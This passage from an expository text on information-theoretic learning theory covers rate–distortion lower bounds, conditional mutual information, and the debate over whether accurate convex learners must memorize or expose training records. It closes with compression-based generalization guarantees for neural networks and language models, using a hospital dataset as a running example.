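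For a threshold on one marker, we can compute both the information a learner needs and the information the labels provide. Suppose the readings and the prior on the threshold are both uniform between 0 and 1. Then h(θ) = 0 and d = μ = 1, so a learner with average error D needs at least ln(1/(2eD)) nats. The first patient's label provides 1/2 nat about the threshold on average, the second 1/3, and the hundredth 1/101. The 100 labels together provide 4.20 nats, so the average error is at least 0.28%. The best learner puts its threshold midway between the highest healthy reading and the lowest ill one, and its average error is 1/204, or 0.49%.

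Unlimited precision is not a problem here, unlike in the earlier results on thresholds, because the learner knows how readings and thresholds are distributed, and the labels of 100 patients carry a limited amount of information.

For general classes of VC dimension v, Nokleby and Beirami show that the data supply at most about v ln(n/v) nats. This gives a lower bound on the error of order (v/n)^(v/d), where d is the number of parameters. The bound matches the known rate of v/n, up to logarithmic factors, when d equals v. If v is larger than d, the exponent exceeds 1 and the bound is too weak to match that rate.

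### Error as information

Under one particular loss, the inequality between demand and supply becomes an equation. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, consider a learner that meets T patients one after another. Before seeing each label it states a probability for every possible label, and it then pays the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. Its excess log loss is what it pays beyond the payment of someone who knows θ. For the best possible learner, which predicts by Bayes' rule,

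average excess log loss = I(θ;S)/T.

This follows from the chain rule. The expected excess loss on each prediction equals the information that the next label gives about θ, and these amounts add up to I(θ;S). In the threshold example, the expected loss on the first prediction is 1/2 nat higher than it would be for someone who knew the threshold, and on the hundredth it is 1/101 nat higher. The average excess over all 100 patients is 0.042 nats.

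A larger I(θ;S) now means more total error because there was more to learn, but this does not reverse the argument. Each nat adds to the error only once, when the learner makes a prediction without it. For any given truth, a learner that has already taken in more information predicts the next patient better.

For complicated models I(θ;S) is hard to calculate, so Jeon and Van Roy bound it with another rate–distortion function. Let H(ε) be the fewest nats that a summary of θ must contain if the details it omits would improve predictions by at most ε nats per patient. Then

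the largest value of min(H(ε)/T, ε) ≤ average excess log loss ≤ the smallest value of H(ε)/T + ε.

For the upper bound, learning the summary adds at most H(ε) to the total loss, and ignoring the rest adds at most ε per patient. For the lower bound, suppose the average loss is below H(ε)/T. A second data set of the same size would then be a summary with fewer than H(ε) nats, so it must omit details whose absence adds more than ε to the loss per patient. A learner with only that much data must therefore lose more than ε per patient. Since H(ε) falls as ε rises, the two bounds never differ by more than a factor of two.

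They apply the upper bound to data generated by a random neural network with P independent weights, L layers and output noise of variance σ². The best learner's average excess is at most

(P/2T) × [1 + ln(1 + 2LT/(σ²P))].

With a million weights, ten layers, σ² = 1 and 100 million examples, this is 0.043 nats. It grows only logarithmically with depth, whereas the older worst-case bounds that Jeon and Van Roy cite grow in proportion to P × L. If the prior concentrates most of the output weight on a few hidden units, a network can have infinitely many of them and still be approximated well with finite information. With d inputs and a parameter K that controls this concentration, the excess is of order dK/T, up to logarithms.

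These network results are only upper bounds, and they apply to an ideal Bayesian learner that nobody can run on a large network. Jeon and Van Roy cite experiments in which an ordinary optimizer achieved the predicted rates on data from random networks with one hidden layer. The agreement is poorer for language models. Hoffmann and colleagues' widely used fit has an error term that falls only as T^(−0.28), whereas it would fall as 1/T if the amount of information to be learned were fixed. Jeon and Van Roy infer that current training methods extract far less from each example than they could. But the equation above allows another explanation, which is that the information text contains about its source keeps growing as T^0.72. In that case, even the best learner's error would fall only as T^(−0.28).

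### A bound for a fixed learner

All of these bounds concern the best learner, so the hospital cannot use them to find out what is wrong with the one it uses. Sugiyama and Uchida fix the learner and ask how little data it would need if someone chose the examples as well as possible. They keep one true distribution, divide its inputs into regions, such as age bands, and use a random region as the source instead of a distribution drawn from a prior.

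| Compression | Truth drawn from a prior | Sugiyama and Uchida |
|---|---|---|
| Source symbol | The true distribution θ | A random region of one true distribution |
| Encoder | Independent sampling | Any strategy for choosing examples from the regions drawn |
| Codeword | The training set | The training set, at b bits per example |
| Decoder | Any learner | One given learner |
| Distortion | Excess risk | Error on the regions drawn |
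| Block length | One truth | k regions |
| Rate | I(θ;S) | bn/k bits per region |

As k grows, the error on the regions drawn approaches the population risk. For finite k, Sugiyama and Uchida use finite-blocklength theory, which calculates how much worse short codes are than the long-block limit. To keep the error at or below d with probability at least 1 − ε, the learner needs a rate of at least

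R(d) + √(V/k) × Q⁻¹(ε) + smaller corrections.

R(d) is the learner's own rate–distortion function, the rate it needs as k goes to infinity. V is the variance in the number of bits required across regions and runs. Q⁻¹(ε) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability ε, which is 2.33 for ε = 1%. With 100 regions, the second term therefore adds 0.23 standard deviations to the required rate.

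V is the sum of two parts. The first is the average variance within a region, caused by the choice of examples and the learner's randomness. Sugiyama and Uchida interpret it as overfitting, and some of its terms resemble quantities used in stability theory to measure how much a learner's loss changes when its data change slightly. The second part is the variance between regions in the average number of bits required. They interpret it as a mismatch between the learner's assumptions and the task. For example, a learner that fits straight lines needs little data for age bands where risk rises steadily and much more where the trend curves.

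The second interpretation holds only if the learner's assumptions suit some regions. If they are equally wrong everywhere, every region is equally hard and the variance between regions is zero. The mismatch then has to appear in R(d).

The theorem rests on six numbered assumptions. Four are mostly technical:

- The error measure is bounded (I).
- There is a finite lowest error that the learner can approach at a finite rate (III).
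- The target error lies strictly between that minimum and the level that requires no data, and ε lies strictly between 0 and 1 (V).
- The number of bits required has a finite third moment, so that a central limit theorem applies (VI).

The other two assumptions are more restrictive. Assumption II is that, for many regions, the learner needs no more data to learn them together than to learn each separately. A learner that fits straight lines can violate this, because a different line may fit each age band well even when no single line fits them all. Assumption IV is that some optimal sampling strategy meets the target error exactly, which in effect lets the strategy pick any example from a region.

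The bound allows the best possible choice of examples, so it also holds for independent sampling. It may be very loose there, because it counts each example as b bits, however little the example reveals. If a record contains a million bits, a requirement of 10 million bits translates into only ten records.

### Two quantities called information

In this section information limits how low the risk can go, while in earlier sections it limited how large the gap could be. Nokleby and Beirami stress that I(θ;S) and I(S;W) are different quantities. I(θ;S) depends on the prior and the number of examples but not on the learner, while I(S;W) does depend on the learner. I(S;W) is the sum of the information W carries about θ, which must be large enough to satisfy the converse, and the information it carries about sampling noise, which is the only part the bound on the gap penalizes.

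More data can therefore increase the useful information while reducing the generalization gap. In the normal example, going from 100 to 10,000 draws raises I(θ;S) from 2.31 to 4.61 nats and lowers the posterior mean's excess risk from 1/101 to 1/10,001. The gap is twice the excess risk in both cases. By contrast, storing patients' records in the last digits of a weight greatly increases I(S;W) without adding any information about θ.

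The two readings can be combined. Nokleby and Beirami observe that the excess risk, the population risk and the generalization gap are all equal if the true rule makes no mistakes and the learner fits its data perfectly, so a lower bound on one is a lower bound on the others. For the threshold with 100 patients, the average error is at least 0.28% by the converse, and at most CMI/100, with CMI in bits, by Steinke and Zakynthinou's theorem for such learners. So every learner that fits these data perfectly has a CMI of at least 0.28 bits, averaged over thresholds, and at least as much sampling-noise information.

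### The need for a prior

Without a distribution over truths, the converse is empty. If only one θ is possible, R(D) and I(θ;S) are both zero. The bound depends on how uncertain the prior is. For a normal mean with prior variance v, the same calculation as before gives

D ≥ 1/(n + 1/v).

With n = 100, this is 1/101 when v = 1 but 1/10,100 when v = 0.0001, because the second prior carries as much information as 10,000 draws. A hospital that uses the second prior when the first is correct will expect about a hundredth of the attainable risk.

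The prior can serve purely as a tool for proving lower bounds. Nokleby and colleagues note that the average risk under any prior is a lower bound on the worst-case risk, so we can choose the prior that gives the strongest bound. As v grows, the bound above approaches 1/n. The sample mean has an excess risk of exactly 1/n for every θ, so no learner has a lower worst-case excess risk.

A learner that does well on average over the prior can still do badly for a rare θ, and the prior itself may be wrong. Jeon and Van Roy show that a learner with the wrong prior incurs at most KL(true prior‖assumed prior) nats of extra log loss in total. If the assumed prior gives every set of truths at least a tenth of its real probability, the extra loss is at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, or 0.023 per patient over 100 patients. But if it rules out truths that do occur, the KL divergence is infinite. Their bound for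 a linear regression that wrongly ignores one input includes a term that remains however much data the learner sees.

One can also avoid choosing a prior by considering the worst θ. Jeon and Van Roy restate a classical theorem that, under suitable conditions, the lowest possible worst-case log loss equals the channel capacity divided by T. The capacity is the largest I(θ;S) that any prior can produce. For an unbounded normal mean, ½ ln(1 + nv) grows without bound as v increases, so the capacity is infinite and the theorem gives no finite bound unless we restrict the possible values of θ.

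Sugiyama and Uchida's version needs a source distribution over regions but no prior over truths. They allow any division of the inputs into regions, and both R(d) and V depend on the division. Two hospitals using the same learner may therefore get different bounds, and different splits between overfitting and mismatch, if one groups patients by age and the other by blood pressure.

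## Whether accuracy in convex optimization requires memorization

For classification, CMI nearly recovers the classical rates, which suggested that conditioning had fixed the mutual information bound. But it does not fix the bound in convex optimization, where every sample-efficient learner has so much CMI on some distribution that the bound on the generalization gap is useless, even though the gap is small. Some researchers conclude that accuracy requires memorizing training examples. Others reply that a compressed version of the learner avoids the memorization and still gives a useful bound.

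### Learning with convex losses

In stochastic convex optimization, a hypothesis w is a vector of d real numbers from a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. The loss of w on an example z must be convex in w and also Lipschitz, which means that moving w changes the loss by at most a constant times the distance moved. Here the set is the unit ball, which consists of all vectors of length at most 1, so a proper learner's output also has length at most 1.

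Livni (2024), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, explains why this setting is a good test. A learner that merely minimizes its training error may need a number of examples proportional to d, because in high dimension some hypotheses fit the sample but fail on new examples. Yet some simple learners need only on the order of 1/ε² examples to reach an excess risk of ε, whatever d is. One is stochastic gradient descent, which takes the examples one at a time and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on the current one. Another minimizes the training error plus a penalty on the length of w. A bound that depends only on the set of hypotheses cannot separate these learners from those that generalize poorly, since they all choose from the same set, but a bound based on what each learner reveals about its data might.

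Most of the dispute concerns two losses. Suppose each hospital record lists d yes-or-no features, coded as 1/√d or −1/√d, so every record is a unit vector. Let μ be the average record in the population, and let ⟨w, z⟩ be the inner product of w and z.

- The linear loss is −⟨w, z⟩. The best hypothesis has length 1 and points in the direction of μ.
- The quadratic loss is ½‖w‖² − ⟨w, z⟩, which is half the squared distance between w and z, minus a constant. The best hypothesis is μ, and the excess risk of w is ½‖w − μ‖².

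The term ½‖w‖² is the same for every example, so it cancels from the generalization gap. If z̄ is the average training record, the gap for both losses is the average of ⟨w, z̄ − μ⟩. Since w has length at most 1, this is no larger than the average length of z̄ − μ, which is at most 1/√n. Every proper learner therefore has a gap of at most 1/√n in any dimension, or 0.01 with 10,000 records. Livni makes the same observation about the quadratic loss, so an information bound that fails here fails on a problem that elementary methods already solve.

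### Floors on information

Livni proves that for every learner that reaches an excess risk of ε with m examples, where ε is below 1/54, there is a distribution under which

I(S;W) ≥ d/(ε⁵m⁶), up to constants and logarithms.

For a learner with the usual excess risk of about 1/√n, the lower bound on the information is d/n^(7/2), so the square-root bound on the generalization gap is at least √d/n^(9/4). Ignoring constants, this exceeds 1 for 100 examples once there are a billion features. The linear growth in d cannot be improved, because a learner that rounds its output to a fine grid reveals only on the order of d ln(1/ε) nats. Livni points out that adding enough noise to erase the information also ruins the accuracy.

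A single record already contains up to d bits, so this result leaves open the possibility that the learner memorizes one record and nothing else. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, rule that out by using CMI, which counts at most 1 bit for each training record. They consider learners that reach an excess risk of ε with high probability on every distribution. For each such learner, if d is at least of order n² ln n, some distribution makes the CMI at least of order

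- 1/ε² for the linear loss, and
- 1/ε for the quadratic loss.

The best learners need these same numbers of examples. For a loss that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the CMI bound on the gap is √(8 CMI/n), so at the optimal sample size the bound stays above a constant while the true gap shrinks. Measuring the information about each pair separately, which often tightens such bounds, gives lower bounds of the same order.

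The floors do not grow with n, because a learner can ignore data it does not need. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 records, uses the quadratic loss and accepts an excess risk of 0.005. The average of 100 records is accurate enough and has a CMI of at most 100 bits. The CMI bound on its gap is 0.24, but its true gap is at most 1/n = 0.0001, the same as for the average of all 10,000 records. A risk limit therefore lets a learner reveal less about its sample, but this does not reduce the gap.

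Learners that depend on only a few of their examples, such as support vector machines, have a small CMI, so the same theorem limits them. Attias and colleagues conclude that no such learner can reach the optimal sample size in convex optimization if the number of examples it retains stays fixed as n and d grow.

Earlier negative results concerned only gradient descent. Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues showed in 2023 that bounds based on I(S;W) and CMI do not shrink for gradient descent, although it generalizes. In their instance, each example has one nonzero coordinate out of 2n², so two examples are rarely nonzero in the same coordinate. According to Yueksel, bounds based on evaluated CMI do not shrink either. Attias and colleagues then showed that the CMI bound fails for every learner that reaches the optimal sample size.

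### A fingerprint in the training mean

A hypothesis can reveal almost every training record and still have a tiny gap. The simplest example is the average of the training records, which minimizes the training error under the quadratic loss. Suppose that each of d = 1,000,000 features is an independent fair coin flip, so μ = 0, and that the hospital publishes the average z̄ of 10,000 records.

Someone who has a patient's record z can compute the score ⟨z̄, z⟩. If the patient was not in the training set, the score is a sum of many small random terms, and it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(nd) = 0.00001. If the patient was in the training set, the average contains z itself with weight 1/n. Since z has length 1, this adds 1/n = 0.0001 to the score, or ten standard deviations. A threshold halfway between the two means classifies almost every record correctly.

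Including a record in the average makes the loss on that record 0.0001 lower than on a new record. The generalization gap is the average of these reductions, so it is also 0.0001. The reduction is far too small to matter to the hospital, but it is large compared with the noise in the score. The gap depends on the size of the reduction, 1/n, while the information depends on the ratio of the reduction to the noise, √(d/n). With only 100 features, this ratio would be 0.1, and one could infer very little from a single score about who was in the training set.

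Here the CMI is almost the full 10,000 bits, and the CMI bound on the gap is 2.35. The linear part of the loss lies between −1 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 2 even without the CMI bound.

### Why every accurate learner leaves one

A learner that is accurate on every distribution leaves the fingerprint even if it computes something other than the average. The fingerprinting argument, which comes from research on privacy, proves this. We can follow it for the linear loss.

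Draw μ at random, with independent coordinates centred on zero and a typical length of 2ε. An accurate learner has a risk within ε of the best possible value, −‖μ‖, so

⟨W, μ⟩ is at least about 2ε − ε = ε.

The learner doesn't know μ, so its output has to change when μ changes. In the example of the normal mean, the rate of that change equalled the correlation between the output and the noise in the sample, multiplied by n. A similar identity holds for yes-or-no features. If the coordinates of μ follow a suitable beta distribution, averaging the identity over μ gives the lemma that Yueksel attributes to Steinke and Ullman:

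average of Σ ⟨W, zᵢ − μ⟩ = κ × average of ⟨W, μ⟩,

where the sum runs over the training records and κ + 1 is one divided by the average of ‖μ‖². Here κ is about 1/(4ε²), so the scores of the training records add up to at least about 1/(4ε).

This total must come from many records. When d is at least 32n, the squares of the scores usually add up to at most about 2, because the records point in nearly perpendicular directions and W has length at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, m scores whose squares sum to 2 add up to at most √(2m), so reaching the total takes at least about 1/(32ε²) records. The score of a fresh record has a standard deviation of at most 1/√d, also because W has length at most 1. In high dimension, on the order of 1/ε² training records therefore stand out from fresh ones.

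### From information to identified records

Attias and colleagues show that an adversary can identify individual training records from the hypothesis, so the large CMI is not just a little information about each of many unidentifiable records. The adversary knows the data distribution, sees the hypothesis and receives one record at a time. For the linear loss, it recognizes on the order of 1/ε² training records with constant probability, and the probability that it mistakes any of n fresh records for a training record can be made arbitrarily small by taking d large enough.

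Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in $\ell_p$ Stochastic Convex Optimization*, lower the required dimension from order n² ln n to order n, times a logarithm of the allowed rate of false accusations. They also locate the accuracy at which tracing becomes unavoidable. In the unit ball, and for a fixed level of differential privacy, the best private learners have an excess risk of about

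1/√n + √d/n,

up to constants and logarithms. With 10,000 records and 1,000,000 features, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.1. A hospital that accepts a risk somewhat above 0.1 can use a private learner, from which nobody can reliably trace even one record. For a hospital that wants an excess risk α well below 0.1, there is a problem in which every learner that accurate exposes on the order of 1/α² records under some distribution.

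This sharp boundary does not hold for classification. No learner can learn thresholds on an infinite line under differential privacy, but Voitovych and colleagues show that a class of VC dimension v can be learned while exposing at most on the order of v ln² n training records. A class can therefore be impossible to learn privately even when learning it requires exposing far less than a fixed share of the data.

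Tracing also differs from memorization in the earlier rare-conditions problem, where an accurate classifier had to store most of its records' contents. In the convex problem, the 10,000 records contain 10 billion bits, while a suitably rounded hypothesis contains only a modest number of bits per feature. Someone who already has a record can check whether the hospital used it, but generally cannot recover the records from the hypothesis.

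### What the losses reveal

Measures that depend only on losses, such as evaluated CMI, can be much smaller than CMI, so the lower bounds on CMI do not automatically apply to them. Yueksel therefore studies one of the smallest such measures. It uses only the difference between the losses on the two records in each pair, and measures how much these differences reveal about which record of each pair the learner used.

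In the example of the training mean, the fresh record's loss exceeds the training record's by 0.0001 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.000014, so the sign of the difference almost always identifies the training record. Yueksel also adds normal noise of standard deviation τ to each difference to measure how precisely an observer must know the difference to identify the training record. The noise reduces the information in the example as follows.

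| Noise τ | Information about the 10,000 coin flips, bits | n/(1 + (τ/ε)²) with ε = 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 4,800 | 2,000 |
| 0.0005 | 280 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.25 |

The formula in the last column is Yueksel's general result, up to constants. For every proper learner with expected excess risk at most ε on a whole family of distributions at the optimal sample size, the largest information over the family is of order n/(1 + (τ/ε)²). The theorem covers linear predictors with a smooth convex loss such as the logistic loss, with or without certain penalties on the length of w, when d is at least of order n. The lower bound holds on average over a prior on the family that is fixed before the learner, so it does not depend on a single unusual distribution chosen for that learner. Yueksel also checked the main results in the proof language Lean.

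Every proper learner in these problems has a gap of at most order 1/√n. The bounds based on loss differences still stay above a constant because they multiply the information by the range of the loss, which is of order 1, while a typical loss difference is of order ε. In experiments with 50 to 3,000 examples and 64 times as many features, Yueksel estimated about 0.9 bits of information per pair. For the training mean, the usual bound stayed near 2.1, between 128 and 6,290 times the gap.

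Replacing the range with the root-mean-square loss difference solves the problem, and the resulting bound is only 12 to 13% above the gap in the same experiments. But this bound holds without any information measure, because an average cannot exceed the root mean square. Estimating the bound also requires losses on fresh records, and a hospital that has those can estimate the gap directly.

Yueksel also shows when accuracy does not require memorization. If the slope of the loss is zero at w = 0, the learner that always outputs zero is optimal and reveals nothing about the data. Memorization is also unnecessary in low dimension. For a loss with Lipschitz constant 1 and no penalty, rounding an accurate learner's hypothesis adds at most ε to the excess risk and limits the information to about d log₂(1 + 2/ε) bits. With 20 measurements per patient and ε = 0.01, this is about 153 bits, regardless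 of how many records the hospital has.

### A stand-in from a random projection

In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) apply the idea of a compressed stand-in to CMI. They project the hypothesis onto k random directions, add noise to the k resulting numbers to limit the information they carry, and map the result back to d dimensions. As in the earlier lossy bound, the stand-in's average gap may be at most ε smaller than the original's, and ε is added to the bound.

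For the linear loss, k = 1 is enough. Let g be a random vector whose coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Replace w with ⟨g, w⟩g, which depends on the data only through the single number ⟨g, w⟩. For any one g this is a terrible approximation of w, but its average over g is exactly w. Because the linear loss is proportional to w, the average gap also survives. One number of limited precision can carry only a few nats about the coin flips, whatever d is, and the bound becomes

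gap ≤ 8/√n

for every learner in the unit ball and every distribution on records of length at most 1. The same bound holds for the quadratic loss, since the two losses have the same gap.

This answers the narrow objection that no CMI bound can shrink on these examples as n grows. It does not improve on the elementary argument, which gives 1/√n without any information theory. For the mean of 10,000 records, the new bound is 0.08, the elementary one is 0.01 and the true gap is 0.0001. Sefidgaran and colleagues also obtain a bound of order n^(−1/4) for losses that are Lipschitz in ⟨w, z⟩ but possibly non-convex. They expect a classical argument to give 1/√n there too. They report that an earlier lossy bound is of order 1/n on the gradient descent example, where the ordinary mutual information bound does not shrink.

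For every learner under the linear loss and any r > 0, Sefidgaran and colleagues construct a stand-in with k = 500r ln n whose average gap differs from the original's by at most order n^(−r). For any data distribution, no adversary can identify a fixed share of the training records from the stand-in without also being likely to mistake fresh records for training records, even if it knows the random projection. They conclude that memorization is not necessary for good generalization.

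### Testing the stand-in

The condition on the stand-in preserves the gap, but a learner can have a small gap without memorizing anything. A learner that ignores its data has no gap, and since every proper learner's gap is at most 1/√n here, its gap is within 1/√n of all of theirs. The theorem adds something new only when r is above 1/2, and even then it concerns the difference between two errors, not whether either error is low.

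Sefidgaran and colleagues also prove a version for population risk, again for the linear loss. For any r below 1/2, it provides a replacement that an adversary cannot trace and whose average risk is within order n^(−r) of the original learner's. But here the projection may depend on the data distribution. If that is allowed, a simpler replacement is to always output the average of the hypotheses that the original learner would produce over all training sets. This average lies in the unit ball because the ball is convex. For the linear loss, it has the same average risk as the original learner, and it contains no information about the sample. The hospital can use neither replacement because it doesn't know the distribution.

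With a random projection chosen in advance, the stand-in keeps the average linear risk on every distribution, since it equals w on average. It does this by leaving the unit ball, growing to about √(d/k) times the length of w. With 10,000 records, r = 1 and the dimension n² ln n from the theorem of Attias and colleagues, d is about 920 million and k about 4,600, so the stand-in is about 450 times as long as w.

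A low linear risk means little outside the ball, because multiplying any useful hypothesis by ten makes its risk ten times as negative. We therefore have to scale the stand-in back into the ball before comparing it with the best allowed hypothesis. Suppose that μ has length 0.05 and the original hypothesis, of length 1, has ⟨w, μ⟩ = 0.04, so its excess risk is 0.01. Shrinking the stand-in to length 1 divides its average ⟨w, μ⟩ by about 450, to about 0.0001. Its excess risk is then almost 0.05, about the same as if the learner always output zero.

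The stand-in can have the same average gap as the mean and still be much less accurate, because the quadratic loss penalizes its extra length. In the earlier example with μ = 0, the mean of 10,000 records has an excess risk of 0.00005. Its stand-in in 920 million dimensions has the same average gap but an excess risk of about 10, even before the noise is added.

Sefidgaran and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem of Attias and colleagues does not cover the stand-in, because the stand-in is too long. They identify the two steps of the fingerprinting argument that fail, both of which assume a length of at most 1. A long hypothesis gives fresh records large random scores, so the training records no longer stand out.

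Attias and colleagues had already considered learners whose outputs lie outside the ball. For the quadratic loss, moving an output to the nearest point of the ball never increases its excess risk or its CMI, so the lower bound of 1/ε on CMI applies to outputs of any length. For the linear case, they modify the loss outside the ball to penalize distance from it, which extends the lower bound of 1/ε² to every output. Under that loss, a stand-in of length 450 would have a loss of at least 448.

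### Which claims conflict

The theorems differ in what they let vary, and most of the apparent contradiction comes from that.

| Result | Which learners | Which distributions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livni | Every learner accurate on all distributions | At least one for each learner | I(S;W) grows with d |
| Attias and colleagues | Every learner accurate on all distributions with high probability | At least one for each learner | CMI of order 1/ε² or 1/ε |
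| Voitovych and colleagues | Every proper learner with expected excess risk α on all distributions | At least one for each learner | About 1/α² traceable records |
| Yueksel | Every proper learner accurate on the family at the optimal sample size | Average over a fixed prior | Loss differences carry order n bits |
| Sefidgaran and colleagues, bound | Every proper learner | All | Gap at most 8/√n |
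| Sefidgaran and colleagues, random stand-in | One stand-in for each learner, outside the ball | All | Nearly the same gap, no tracing |
| Sefidgaran and colleagues, version for risk | A stand-in for each learner and distribution | The one it was built for | Nearly the same linear risk, no tracing |

These statements are consistent. "Memorization is not necessary for good generalization" is true if good generalization means a small gap between training error and population risk, as shown by a learner that ignores its data. The negative results concern low population risk on every distribution, which requires both a small gap and a small training error.

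The two sides disagree about how much the failure of the CMI bound proves. Attias and colleagues think it shows a limit on how well CMI can explain why these learners succeed. Sefidgaran and colleagues reply that the limitation is not inherent in the CMI framework, and their bound supports them in the sense that a CMI calculation can give the right order for the linear loss. But that calculation measures the information in the stand-in, and the hypothesis the hospital uses still exposes its training records.

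A better compression scheme cannot remove the need for memorization in these problems either. If the hospital could compute a stand-in from its records that stayed in the unit ball and had low risk on every distribution, that stand-in would itself be an accurate proper learner. The lower bounds would then apply to it in high dimension and at the optimal sample size, so under some distribution it would have to expose a constant fraction of its training records.

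## What compression shows about trained neural networks

Suppose the hospital trains one neural network on its 10,000 records. It cannot compute I(S;W) from that one data set and one list of weights, because mutual information depends on what the training procedure would have produced from every other data set the hospital might have collected, and on how likely each data set was.

Repeating the training helps only a little in estimating the mutual information. If the hospital collected 1,000 independent data sets and trained a network on each, all 1,000 lists of weights would be different. If we treat the observed frequencies as probabilities, each list identifies its data set, so the estimate is ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats. We would get the same estimate whether the networks had stored every record or their weights were random numbers. A better estimator has to assume something about how the weights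 vary with the data, and with millions of weights and only 1,000 runs, the estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

The true value can also be infinite, as it was for the sample mean. Bu and colleagues give ordinary least-squares regression as another example.

### Substitutes and what they bound

Researchers therefore measure other quantities. One is the KL divergence from a fixed prior, which PAC-Bayesian bounds use. With exact weights and a continuous prior this divergence is infinite, so one adds noise to the weights. If the prior for a weight is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, a weight w with normal noise of variance τ² contributes

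½[w² + τ² − 1 − ln τ²] nats.

A weight of 0.5 contributes 1.93 nats if the network can tolerate only noise of variance 0.01, but 0.22 nats if it can tolerate a variance of 0.5. The total over all weights limits how much the noisy network reveals about the training data, but the original network without noise may reveal far more.

As in the Occam bound, code length limits how much information the compressed network contains about its training data, but the original network may contain more or less.

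| Quantity | Relation to I(S;W) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from a fixed prior, averaged over data sets | at least I(S;W) |
| Average code length of the exact weights | at least I(S;W) |
| Information left after adding noise or compressing | at most I(S;W) |
| Average code length of a lossily compressed network | above or below I(S;W) |
| Sum of the sampling-noise information about each example | at most I(S;W) |

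The last row comes from Morris and colleagues, who also found a case where training runs give a usable lower bound on the information in the weights. They trained small language models on random strings with exactly known entropy. A trained model's predictions can be used to encode its training strings, and the average length of this code is at least the entropy that remains once the model is known. The average number of bits the code saves relative to the strings' original entropy is therefore at most the information in the weights.

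Their models, with between 80,000 and 7 million weights, stored about 3.5 bits per weight at 16-bit precision and 3.8 at 32-bit precision, so most of the extra digits stored nothing about the data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per weight from a similar test with random labels and a different family of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It notes that such figures measure how much the models stored after training, which may be less than their architecture could hold.

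### When compression lowers the risk

Compression can also make a network more accurate. Bu and colleagues start with a trained hypothesis W and compress it to Ŵ without using the data again. Let D(R) be the smallest average increase in training error when Ŵ keeps R nats about W. They prove that the best compression at that rate satisfies

population risk of Ŵ ≤ training error of W + √(2σ²R/n) + D(R).

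Lowering R shrinks the square-root term but raises D(R), so an intermediate rate may give the best guarantee. The theorem proves only that compression lowers a bound on the gap, not that it narrows the gap itself.

Their regression example, with 50 weights, 80 examples and noise of variance 1, shows how much compression can help. From their formulas, least squares has an average training error of 0.375 and a population risk of 2.72, a gap of 2.35. For the true weights, both are 1, so replacing the fitted weights with the true ones adds 0.625 to the training error and removes the gap. This "compression" keeps no information about W, but it requires knowing the true weights.

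A practical method is to sort the learned weights into K clusters and replace each weight with the centre of its cluster. This also lowered the population risk, and K = 2 worked best. Bu and colleagues had chosen true weights that two values could approximate well, so the method built in a correct assumption about the problem. If the true weights had been spread evenly over a wide range, restricting the learned weights to two values could have raised the risk.

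They then tested clustering on two image classifiers, a three-layer network trained on 10% of the MNIST handwritten digits and a convolutional network trained on 20% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained 50 networks of each kind and averaged the results. Their clustering method gives more weight to parameters that strongly affect the training loss, and penalizes large distances between cluster centres. In both cases, clustering raised the training error but reduced the generalization gap by more, so the population risk fell below that of the original networks. The improvement was smaller without the distance penalty.

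Training on a fraction of the data leaves a large generalization gap for compression to remove, but large language models usually have only a small one. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) notes that the gap tends to be extremely small when a model sees its training text only once or a few times. Rounding the weights to about 3 bits then adds around 0.1 nats to the loss per token (a word or piece of a word), with little overfitting to remove. For these models, compression mainly serves to prove that the gap is small.

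### Guarantees for language models

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces compression-based generalization bounds back to work by Arora and colleagues in 2018 and Zhou and colleagues in 2019. Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first informative bounds for large language models by treating each document as one example. A model has hundreds of times more weights than its training set has documents, so they had to compress the model more than a hundredfold, which ruined its predictions.

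Later bounds count tokens instead. At each position in the training text, imagine keeping the preceding text and drawing the next token afresh from the true distribution. Finzi and colleagues bound the average loss on these new tokens by

training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C + loss added by rounding.

C is the code length of the compressed model in nats per training token, V is the number of possible tokens, and Σ measures how much the loss varies. With 3 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight, which is close to the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation, C is about 1/9. For V = 50,000, the terms after the training loss add up to about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the guaranteed loss is about 3.8 nats. This is informative because guessing at random gives a loss of about 11 nats, although 1.8 nats is much larger than the true gap. The guarantee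 covers only new tokens that follow contexts from the training data, not new documents.

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, at 4 bits per weight. They left out the largest model because it did not round properly. As the models grew, C stayed the same, but training loss, Σ and the loss from rounding all fell, so the bound fell too.

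Showing that C itself falls with size requires a code that does not add bits for every weight. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes one. A student model generates candidate batches of text from its own predictions, using random numbers that a receiver can reproduce. A teacher model trained on real text selects one candidate so that the selected batches follow the teacher's distribution. The sender transmits the selected batch's position among the candidates, and both sides train identical students on that batch. After many rounds, the receiver has the trained student without having received the teacher or the real text.

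This is essentially Li and El Gamal's method applied at every training step. If the teacher's and student's distributions over a batch differ by a KL divergence of k bits, the step takes at most k + 2 log₂(1 + k) + 5.21 bits on average to encode. The sender transmits only what the student does not yet predict, however many weights the student has. Encoding could require trying around 2^k candidates per step, but a guarantee requires only the code's length, which Qiu and colleagues calculate by comparing the two models during training.

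For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the code uses about 1 bit per weight. The terms C ln V and √(2C) add up to about 0.64 nats, compared with 2.0 at 4 bits per weight. Qiu and colleagues report better guarantees than 4-bit rounding would give even if rounding did not reduce accuracy. The code length per weight also falls as models grow, roughly as a power law, so the guaranteed gap shrinks.

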